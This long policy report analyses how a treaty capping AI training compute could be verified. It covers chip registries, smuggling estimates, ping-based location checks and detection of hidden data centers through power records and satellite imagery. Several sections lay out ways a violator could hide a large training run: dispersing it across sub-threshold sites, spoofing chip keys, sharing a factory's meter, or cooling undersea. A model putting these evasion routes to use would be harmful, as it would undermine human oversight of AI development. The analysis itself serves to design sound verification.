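In ordinary training, the chips exchange corrections after every batch. This requires extremely fast connections, so developers put the chips in one building. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Rahman simulates how much training this could allow under the strictest limits in the literature, a 2025 treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations and require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. In the simulation, every site stays below the registration threshold, has an ordinary broadband connection, and can run for up to 740 days.

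The simulation multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor η, which is itself a product:

η = η(synchronization) × η(compression) × η(copies) × η(splitting).

Copies of the model that train separately for many steps drift apart, which reduces efficiency by 2 to 10 percent. Compressing the changes before sending them reduces it by about 1 percent. Averaging many copies usually reduces it the most, multiplying it by a factor between 0.90 and 0.15. A final factor applies only when a model is too big for one site and has to be split among several. Rahman then applies a separate penalty for quality, because a small site has little memory and can hold only a small model, which the developer must train on far more data than would be efficient.

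| Size of run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Ideal single-site run giving equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted size by only about three. Spreading a run over tiny sites therefore looks cheap at 10^25 and close to pointless at 10^26, at least with the methods Rahman models. The quality penalty may be too harsh, because developers often overtrain small models to make them cheaper to run. Costs also rise much less steeply if each site can be larger, so the run size at which dispersal stops being worthwhile depends on the registration threshold.

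The lower rows are long extrapolations. The largest published run using these methods, Covenant-72B, took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about half as many as the smallest run in the table and a two-hundredth as many as the largest. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies. More cautious assumptions about splitting models reduce the quality-adjusted total at 2,000 sites by 49 percent. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good data, which is doubtful at 10^26 operations. The finding that dispersed sites could exceed 10^24 operations is much better supported than any particular price for a run of 10^26.

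### Which clusters would have to register

Proposed thresholds for registering clusters differ by a factor of about 6,000. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s, while the 2025 treaty proposal sets the limit at 16 chips. A cluster a third the size of the order's threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. The order also required developers to report the run itself, but anyone who hid the run would have had no separate duty to report a cluster of that size.

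Both rules measure only speed. Rahman argues that they should also measure memory, because some older chips are slow but have a lot of it. Fifty of them can stay under the 16-H100 speed limit with three times the memory of 16 H100s, so each site can train a larger model and avoid much of the quality penalty. Rahman would require any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to be registered even if it is slow. In the simulation, this cuts the largest model an unregistered site can hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A violator would need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly 50 percent more.

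A state would hardly notice the extra money, but the extra sites might expose the operation, because more sites mean more purchases and more employees who might talk. If, for illustration, each site independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the operation away, the chance of detection would be 3 percent with 34 sites, 16 percent with 170 and 99 percent with 4,706. Rahman recommends combining the memory rule with a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Rahman rates the registry and whistleblower programs as highly effective against private developers, but rates the registry medium and whistleblower programs low against states. Monitoring internet traffic gets a very low rating against both. These ratings are judgments, and nobody has tested them against a real attempt.

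### Training that looks like ordinary service

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grading system scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the successful ones more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, the same kind of work a chip does when a model answers a customer. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that this inference can take up most of the time in each training step and runs on the same software as commercial service.

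The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning jobs with up to 1,920 chips for updating the model and up to 8,576 for inference. If both peaks belonged to the same job, 82 percent of its chips were doing inference. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), every chip alternates between updating the model and inference, so an inspector could not separate the two by looking at which machines do what. Inference is also easier to spread across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) points out that a site that only produces attempts needs less memory and can send back just the text and its scores over an ordinary internet connection.

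Reinforcement learning after pretraining can greatly change a model's abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller model.

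A regime therefore has to specify whether the attempts count toward the size of a run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, with four-fifths of the latter going to producing attempts. The run totals 1.2 × 10^26 operations if the attempts count and 8.8 × 10^25 if they don't, so it exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if they count. Counting them is safer, but it requires verifiers to distinguish generating attempts for training from serving customers.

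Pachocki proposes that companies base shared limits on pretraining loss, which would adjust automatically as pretraining methods improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. That omission looks substantial. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that among open-weight models with the same pretraining loss, capabilities still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. More basically, a verifier can't use loss to find an undeclared run, because measuring loss requires access to the model. Even a regime that defined its limits by loss would have to search for chips, power and people.

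### A design run for each route

A run of 10^26 operations leaves very different traces depending on how it is carried out. The table compares three routes, using the arithmetic above for the first two and Rahman's simulation for the third.

| Route | Computing power | What a search would have to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden site | 32,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days | One site drawing 45 MW |
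| Hidden use of a declared site | 2.9 million chip-days | 8 percent of a year's work at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Many small sites | 75,000 H100-equivalents for up to 740 days | 4,706 sites drawing about 22 kW each |

A chip registry is more likely to reveal the 75,000 chips missing in a dispersed run than the 32,000 missing in a run at a single hidden site. Satellites and electricity records are more likely to reveal the single site, which draws 45 megawatts, than thousands of small ones. A run that misuses declared chips need not involve missing chips or unexplained power use, so only a record of what the chips were doing would help detect it. If a regime calculated every component's sensitivity for the hidden site alone, it would overestimate how well satellites detect dispersed runs and have no estimate for misuse of declared chips.

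Each route therefore needs its own design run, specified by number of operations, duration and site size. The duration should be the longest that a violator might plausibly accept. A search that reliably finds sites above 20 megawatts and nothing smaller would find the 90-day run in the table but miss the same run stretched over nine months at 15 megawatts. A certificate that covers all three routes can apply only to runs above the largest of the three minimum detectable sizes. If the search can find dispersed runs only above 3 × 10^26 operations, even very good satellites cannot lower the certificate's threshold to 10^26.

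### What a certificate at 10^26 leaves open

Rahman uses Epoch AI's estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Someone could secretly train one or several models of either size, and a certificate that no undeclared run had reached 10^26 operations would still be true. The European Commission also couldn't use that certificate to check whether anyone had ignored the EU's duty to report, which begins at 10^25.

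The sensitivity behind the certificate is also lower for smaller runs. Suppose inspectors at the 100,000-chip site check 30 randomly chosen chip-days of work over a year and always recognize a hidden run when they see part of it. By the sampling formula used for foxes, they have a 92 percent chance of catching a run of 10^26 operations, which takes up 8 percent of the site's work. A run of 10^25 takes up 0.8 percent, and the chance of catching it is 21 percent. They would need about 310 checks to raise that chance to 92 percent.

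If Ho's tenfold rate is right, a training run of 10^25 operations in December 2027 will achieve what one of 10^26 achieves now, and the regime's lower sensitivity to the smaller run will be the figure that matters. A regime with the resources to search only for the larger run should still calculate its sensitivity at 10^25 operations and report both sensitivities on the certificate, much as the Swedish tapeworm study reran its model at lower design prevalences.

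## How much assurance can a count of chips give?

A chip registry would list every AI chip above some level of performance, with its owner and location. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs 32,000 H100-equivalents. If the run took place at a hidden site, those chips would either be away from their registered locations or not be registered at all. The registry's value therefore depends on whether it is complete and its locations are correct. Inspectors can test the locations by picking chips from the list and asking to see them, but this cannot reveal unlisted chips.

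### Shavit's directory of chip owners

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that a consortium of governments follow every advanced AI chip from the factory to its final owner. At the time, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips fine enough for efficient training. Governments would monitor the production lines, perhaps by continuous video, and would find new plants by tracking sales of the lithography machines that print the circuits. Many more companies cut and package chips than make them, so whoever last held a missing chip would be held responsible for it. When a chip reached its owner, the consortium would record its unique number in a directory and update the entry whenever the chip changed hands or broke.

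Inspectors would then choose chips at random and examine them, either in the data center or at a neutral site. They would compare serial numbers, look for tampering and read a log of the chip's recent work. The serial number is enough to show whether the owner still has the chip.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors this would take. In a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a run about 13 times larger, on H100s, would take only about 6,000 checks a year.

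No government has set up such a registry. Since 2023, practical work has focused on tracking exported chips, because smugglers have been taking them to China in breach of US export controls. That work has produced most of the evidence on how well a registry might perform.

### Checking listed chips at random

Suppose a registry lists 10 million chips and a violator has moved 32,000 of them to a hidden site. Both figures are assumptions. One listed chip in about 312 is then missing, and the sampling formula for foxes gives the number of random checks needed to find at least one of them with probability p:

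n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − 32,000 ÷ 10,000,000).

If 32,000 chips are missing from a registry of 10 million, a 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes 935 checks, and a 99 percent chance takes 1,437. For a run of 10^25 operations, with 3,200 chips missing, a 95 percent chance takes about 9,360 checks. A real registry would probably be larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. With 32,000 chips missing from a combined list of 18.9 million, a 95 percent chance takes about 1,770 checks, which is still a small job.

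If the violator stretches the run to 270 days, only about 10,700 chips are missing, and one round of 935 checks has only a 63 percent chance of finding any of them. Three rounds, 90 days apart, bring the chance back to 95 percent. Shavit found more generally that, with regular inspections, stretching a run improves the violator's chance of evasion by less than 5 percent.

The formula assumes that each check is an independent draw, and an inspector can easily violate that assumption by accident. AI chips usually sit eight to a server, and someone who diverts chips is likely to take whole servers. An inspector who visits 117 servers and counts all the chips in each will report 936 checks. If the eight chips in a server are always present or missing together, the inspector has made only 117 independent checks, and the chance of finding a missing chip is 31 percent.

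Checking one company at a time also weakens the search. Shavit points out that several owners could each contribute a small share of their chips to a joint run, particularly if a government made them. An inspector who audited only one owner would have far fewer of the run's chips to find. Shavit proposes sampling from all owners' chips as if they were a single stock.

A missing chip also doesn't prove a violation. If 1 percent of the entries are out of date because owners have sold, scrapped or moved chips without reporting it, 935 checks would find about nine innocent discrepancies and three diverted chips. Inspectors would have to follow up every discrepancy, as veterinary laboratories do with positive tests, and an owner who had diverted chips would have a strong incentive to blame outdated records.

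### Chips that never entered the list

All of this applies only to chips on the list. The sensitivity of the registry as a whole is

registry sensitivity = coverage × detection within the list,

where coverage is the probability that the chips for a design run would have to come from the list. The table shows the result for several assumed levels of coverage.

| Coverage | Sensitivity with 935 checks | Sensitivity with 1,437 checks |
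|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 99% |
| 80% | 76% | 79% |
| 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 20% | 19% | 20% |

Once coverage falls much below 100 percent, extra inspections add almost nothing.

Coverage can be close to zero even when a registry lists 99 percent of the world's chips. If there are 10 million chips, the unlisted 1 percent is 100,000 chips, enough for three design runs. A violator would choose those chips because they are unlisted, and coverage would be close to zero if the violator could get hold of a third of them. Multiplying 99 percent by 95 percent to report a sensitivity of 94 percent would therefore be a mistake.

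A run could also use a mix of listed and unlisted chips. If half of its 32,000 chips come from the list, 935 checks have a 78 percent chance of finding at least one missing. The chance falls to 26 percent if only a tenth come from the list.

The production total could be off by 1 percent without any dishonesty, because factories discard defective chips, suppliers replace faulty ones under warranty, and owners take old servers apart. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run and followed the sealed crates to their destination. This was expensive and open to abuse, and is hard to do for millions of chips. Chips can at least be counted one by one, whereas nuclear inspectors have to measure much of their material in bulk.

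Outside estimates have errors far larger than 1 percent. In January 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. In April, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put 660,000 at roughly 3 percent of the stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The two counts may cover different chips, or Epoch may have revised its data. Either way, the difference is enough chips for more than a hundred design runs. Factory records would be much more accurate, but a verifier would need access to them, including those of Chinese factories.

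Chips sold before a registry begins are a separate problem. In 2023, Shavit warned that hundreds of thousands were already in use, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to upgrade or even find them. Millions more have come into use since then. A registry cannot detect a training run small enough to use only chips that are missing from it.

### How many chips have leaked

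Smuggling to China provides the best evidence of how many chips can evade controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even the low end of that range would be enough for nine design runs.

Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege were diverted or disappeared, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90 percent of that total, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up, assuming that investigators had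 detected about a quarter of all diversion. The resulting median was 530,000.

The detection rate matters most, and nobody has measured it. Epoch based its central estimate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which found that authorities detect about 25 percent of the former and 33 percent of the latter. Epoch gives a range of 10 to 80 percent in its main text but 10 to 60 percent in a note.

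The second calculation starts from the black market inside China. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of sellers by a range for each seller's annual sales, from about 200 to 12,000 chips. After Epoch allowed for chips that bypass these sellers, the median was 700,000 chips. It then averaged random draws from the two calculations. As Epoch acknowledges, this averaging narrows the interval, and because the two calculations share some reported cases, the true uncertainty is probably wider.

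Other estimates look similar, but they are not independent. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch modeled its black-market calculation on that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the same 2024 figure to estimate a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. If the think tank's assumptions about sellers are wrong, all three estimates will be off.

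Most of these chips are probably not in one place. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. To collect 32,000 from such sources, a buyer would need dozens of deals, each involving people who might talk. A single diversion on the scale suspected at Megaspeed would also supply enough chips. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's catalog of its sites covered the equivalent of only about 86,000. By Epoch's conversion, the 50,000 unaccounted for equal 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows that none did. Comparing imports with inventory exposed the gap, and a registry would make that comparison routine.

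Public trade records reveal much less smuggling. In them, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, as part of larger contracts with obscure suppliers. At that price, about $30,000 a chip, the 50 shipments would have contained about 440 chips, roughly a thousandth of the number that Epoch believes smugglers moved. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. It had few documents and counted only chips named explicitly in them.

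Chip smuggling today is an imperfect guide to what would happen under a treaty. Chinese buyers hide smuggled chips from the US government, but Chinese law does not forbid their sale. If China joined a registry and promised owners that they could keep their chips, many might declare them. A government planning a secret training run would want to keep its chips undeclared, and could use the existing black market as cover.

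### Checking a location from a distance

Sending people to look at chips is slow, so much of the recent work concerns remote checks. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University policy center, compared five ways to locate a chip: physical inspection, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based geolocation met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, about these results.

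In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network also causes delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged that such checks could run in software at relatively low cost and recommended combining them with a central registry.

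The Georgetown researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. They recommend pings supplemented by a small number of visits. To see why the combination works, suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million listed chips don't respond on a given day because they are broken, in storage or offline, and that 32,000 diverted chips don't respond either. Almost a quarter of the unresponsive chips are then diverted. If inspectors ask to see 11 unresponsive chips chosen at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. Without the pings, they would need to check 935 chips to have the same chance.

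This works only if diverted chips stop responding. A chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key, and someone with physical access may be able to extract the key and use it to make another device respond in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each chip by tiny physical differences in its hardware. They re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Until a method like this has withstood serious attack, a cautious verifier would still check some of the chips that respond.

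Visits also have weaknesses. Epoch AI describes a Chinese appliance company's $120 million order, which was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

The Georgetown study also has a different purpose from a certificate. Feldgoise told Tavenner that export enforcement aims to disrupt large smuggling rings and that nobody should expect it to stop all smuggling. Finding many diverted chips per dollar serves that aim well. A certificate depends on the chance of missing one block of 32,000 chips. Pings also cannot reach a chip that never entered the registry.

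### The Chip Security Act

US law does not yet require exporters to track AI chips after sale, but Congress is close to changing that. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the measure will probably become law.

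In March, the semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. At the end of November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits.

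The bill would not create a registry good enough for a certificate. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a tracking mechanism, which could be pings, site inspections or statements from the companies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, because owners who know when the auditors are coming can have the chips back in place that day. The 95 percent from 935 checks would then no longer apply.

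The requirement also covers only chips that leave the United States. Under a treaty, China couldn't use it to learn about the millions of chips in the United States, nor could the United States use it to learn about chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

### How much a state could divert

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, contains the most direct estimate of what a determined government could hide. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China prepares for a year before the deal and diverts chips competently, and that the United States carries out the recommended policies competently. The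 range is an 80 percent interval based on judgment and modeling, since no such agreement has existed.

The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's median was about 1.5 million, though in the story itself the secret project has about 500,000. These figures describe what China could divert at the outset. They don't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. The authors think discovery would be very likely for a project of that size, but they are less sure of this than of their claim that better technology, such as reliable lie detectors, would settle the matter by 2040.

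The group wants a deal to start early because a secret project becomes more dangerous once AI is speeding up AI research. It also prefers to let computing power grow while slowing the development of better methods, because methods leak to secret projects, while a project with a fixed stock of hidden chips falls further behind as everyone else adds more. The group therefore estimates how far a secret project could advance relative to the rest of the world. A certificate with a fixed threshold tests only whether the hidden chips suffice for one run, and that threshold becomes easier to reach as the world stock grows.

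Larsen (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, says in *Plan A* that many team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Larsen thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably.

The smuggling record suggests that the upper end of the interval is plausible. Epoch's median estimate exceeds the total of public allegations by about 360,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1.6 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Smugglers moved those chips under export controls that the Georgetown researchers consider inadequate, so stricter enforcement might lower the share. But a government could organize diversion better than scattered traders can.

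Applied to the 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026, the interval is 15,000 to 210,000. The lower end is too small for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days but enough for one in 270 days. If the estimate is even roughly right, a registry's coverage against a state with a year to prepare is low. With an assumed coverage of 20 percent, the registry's sensitivity would be 19 percent, however honestly the inspectors did their 935 checks. Coverage should be higher against a private company, which has no customs service or intelligence agency to help it hide its purchases. With an assumed coverage of 80 percent, the same registry and inspections would have a sensitivity of 76 percent.

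## What can electricity records, heat and satellite images reveal about hidden sites?

A data center that appears on no registry still needs electricity, and nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. For a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days, that means about 45 megawatts, day and night. A registry with poor coverage would miss such a site, but a rival's satellite or the local power company might not. Four things have to happen before anyone finds it. Someone must collect data on the area, the site must give off a sign that appears in those data, an analyst or a program must recognize the sign as a possible data center, and an investigator must check. The sensitivity of the search is therefore a product:

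sensitivity = coverage × visible sign × recognition × follow-up.

Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Four steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time give a sensitivity of 66 percent, and one step that always fails reduces it to zero.

### A 45-megawatt customer

Forty-five megawatts is about what 37,500 American households use on average. A typical local distribution line carries about 6 megawatts (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*), so a site this large would normally need its own high-voltage connection. The utility that supplies it would almost certainly know about it. If the site is on the grid and a regulator can read honest utility records, the first two steps are close to certain.

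Recognizing the hidden site is harder, because many industrial customers use this much power. Parshall finds about fifty industrial sites in the United States that average 150 megawatts or more, among them refineries, steel mills and chip factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The average mine therefore has a capacity of 75 megawatts, and the hidden site would be smaller than that. Its steady consumption would distinguish it from offices and shops, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run around the clock. A regime could reduce the number of candidate sites by requiring cryptocurrency mines to declare themselves too, as Parshall assumes it would.

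A hidden data center might also share a factory's meter. Parshall assumes that the utility would miss the hidden load only if it were no more than a fifth of the factory's own. A 45-megawatt site would then need a factory that draws at least 225 megawatts on average, and there are so few of those that inspectors could visit them all. If the run took 270 days at 15 megawatts, a 75-megawatt factory would be enough, and more factories are that large. The one-fifth limit is a judgment, and nobody has tested how small a share a utility would notice.

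### Loads the size of a few houses

Utilities have a long record of finding much smaller hidden loads. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, an average of 97 megawatts, twice what the 90-day run needs. Parshall estimates the theft involved about 4,000 sites at its peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, used the gaps to locate the thieves, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

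That success only partly carries over to data centers, because one that pays for its power doesn't create the gap between the two measurements that reveals theft. To find it, an analyst has to notice an odd pattern of use. Parshall calculates that a site with 16 H100s would draw about 26 kilowatts, including cooling, and would stand out on its own meter because it uses as much power at night as by day. It would not stand out if it shared a meter with a larger business.

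Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts at random. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could each conceal 16 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations that used faster 8-bit arithmetic and lasted two years would need about 130 such sites, and inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one if they made 2,649 random visits a year. A run of 10^25 would need only 13 sites, which would raise the number of visits to about 24,000 a year, not far below the 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency makes. If 2,048 chips were instead kept at one site, there would be only about 700 possible hosts, but inspectors would have to visit 95 percent of them. These figures assume that a visit always reveals the chips. If visits revealed them only half the time, the 130-site case would need about twice as many.

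The number of sites is uncertain. Parshall used Rahman's simulator but changed its penalty for averaging many copies and assumed a one-gigabit connection. Even with the proposed memory limit, this gave 298 sites for a training run of 10^26 operations, compared with Rahman's 4,706. If each site has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the run, as assumed earlier, the probability that at least one does so falls from 99 to 26 percent.

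All of Parshall's results apply to a country whose meters the verifier can trust, but a government hiding its own run could alter or withhold the records. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard on-site generation as a fairly easy way around power monitoring at any scale. But aerial photographs can reveal generators. In 2024, xAI received permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its data center in Memphis, and photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35.

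### What satellite images measure at known sites

The turbine count comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. One of its two cases is a 100-megawatt facility in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 showed fenced construction yards five months before the developer, Khazna, announced the project. Khazna's statement in October 2024 that it had broken ground matched an image from the day before. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only nearing completion around August.

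Analysts can also roughly estimate a finished site's power from images. Under Epoch AI's *Methodology*, they identify and count the cooling units outside a building, measure the fans, and convert the result into megawatts using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An analyst would therefore usually estimate a 45-megawatt site at between 32 and 63 megawatts, so an alarm set at 40 megawatts could easily miss it.

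Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an Epoch AI range of 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, which has a published capacity of 300 megawatts. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, although one building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

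### Finding a site that nobody has pointed out

In all these cases, analysts knew where to look. Knowing the location helps with measuring a site, but we can learn little from these cases about the chance of finding a hidden one. The Federation of American Scientists warns that its methods may not be able to find large data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. It calls automated detection mostly conceptual at present.

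Epoch AI finds most of its sites through news reports, company announcements, databases and social media. For example, a newspaper reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. An analyst who knew they were in Madison County searched images of the county for cleared land, then identified the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. Occasionally, Epoch AI first finds a site in the images. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, the team came across Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby, though it was already searching a business park known for data centers.

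On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 15 percent from 2025, so coverage has grown quickly. The 46 percent figure understates what a determined search could find, because Epoch AI leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and concentrates on the largest. It also overstates the chance of finding a site that its owner is trying to hide, since most owners of the sites in the database issued press releases.

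The closest thing to a measured detection rate comes from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. They think cooling explains the difference. A 10-megawatt data center fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs an array of cooling towers, which only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a shipping container.

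The test was small, and the owners weren't hiding anything. Even a classifier that found 30 out of 30 sites could have a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verifiers can't rule out an actively concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The 32,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP fall within that range.

### Heat on land

A disguised building still has to get rid of its heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, because the chips inside never stop running. The British company SatVu has photographed the heat from the largest US cryptocurrency mine. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, the company could tell which chillers and transformers were working. SatVu's newest satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish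 objects 3.5 meters across.

SatVu sells these images and already knew where the mine was. No comparable test shows how often an analyst could pick out an unknown data center among other hot sites such as steel mills and bakeries. For now, thermal images look more useful for checking a suspect building than for searching a country. A supposed warehouse that gives off no unusual heat on several satellite passes is unlikely to be running a 45-megawatt cluster.

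Underground sites would be harder to see, but they would still have to release heat. Scher and Thiergart note that geophysical methods for detecting underground construction already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten add that vibration and noise sensors must be close to the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a territory.

### Data centers under the sea

Seawater could carry away a data center's heat without any visible cooling equipment. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) assesses this possibility for a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods. Nobody has built an underwater data center close to this size. Microsoft's best-known experiment, on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 240 kilowatts and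 contained no chips of the kind used to train AI.

Power and cooling would be manageable, and repairs would be the main obstacle. Microsoft's sealed servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, but technicians couldn't reach the ones that did fail. In a large training run, many faults are in the connections between chips, and someone has to unplug a part or clean a fiber to fix them. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 chips. Teague and colleagues think a state could compensate with large amounts of spare equipment, but that this would be very expensive and time-consuming.

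Once running, such a cluster would be hard to detect:

- **Heat:** In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat until any warming at the surface disappeared into natural variation of about 0.3 to 0.5 degrees Celsius. In very calm water the surface could warm by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees, which a satellite might pick up.
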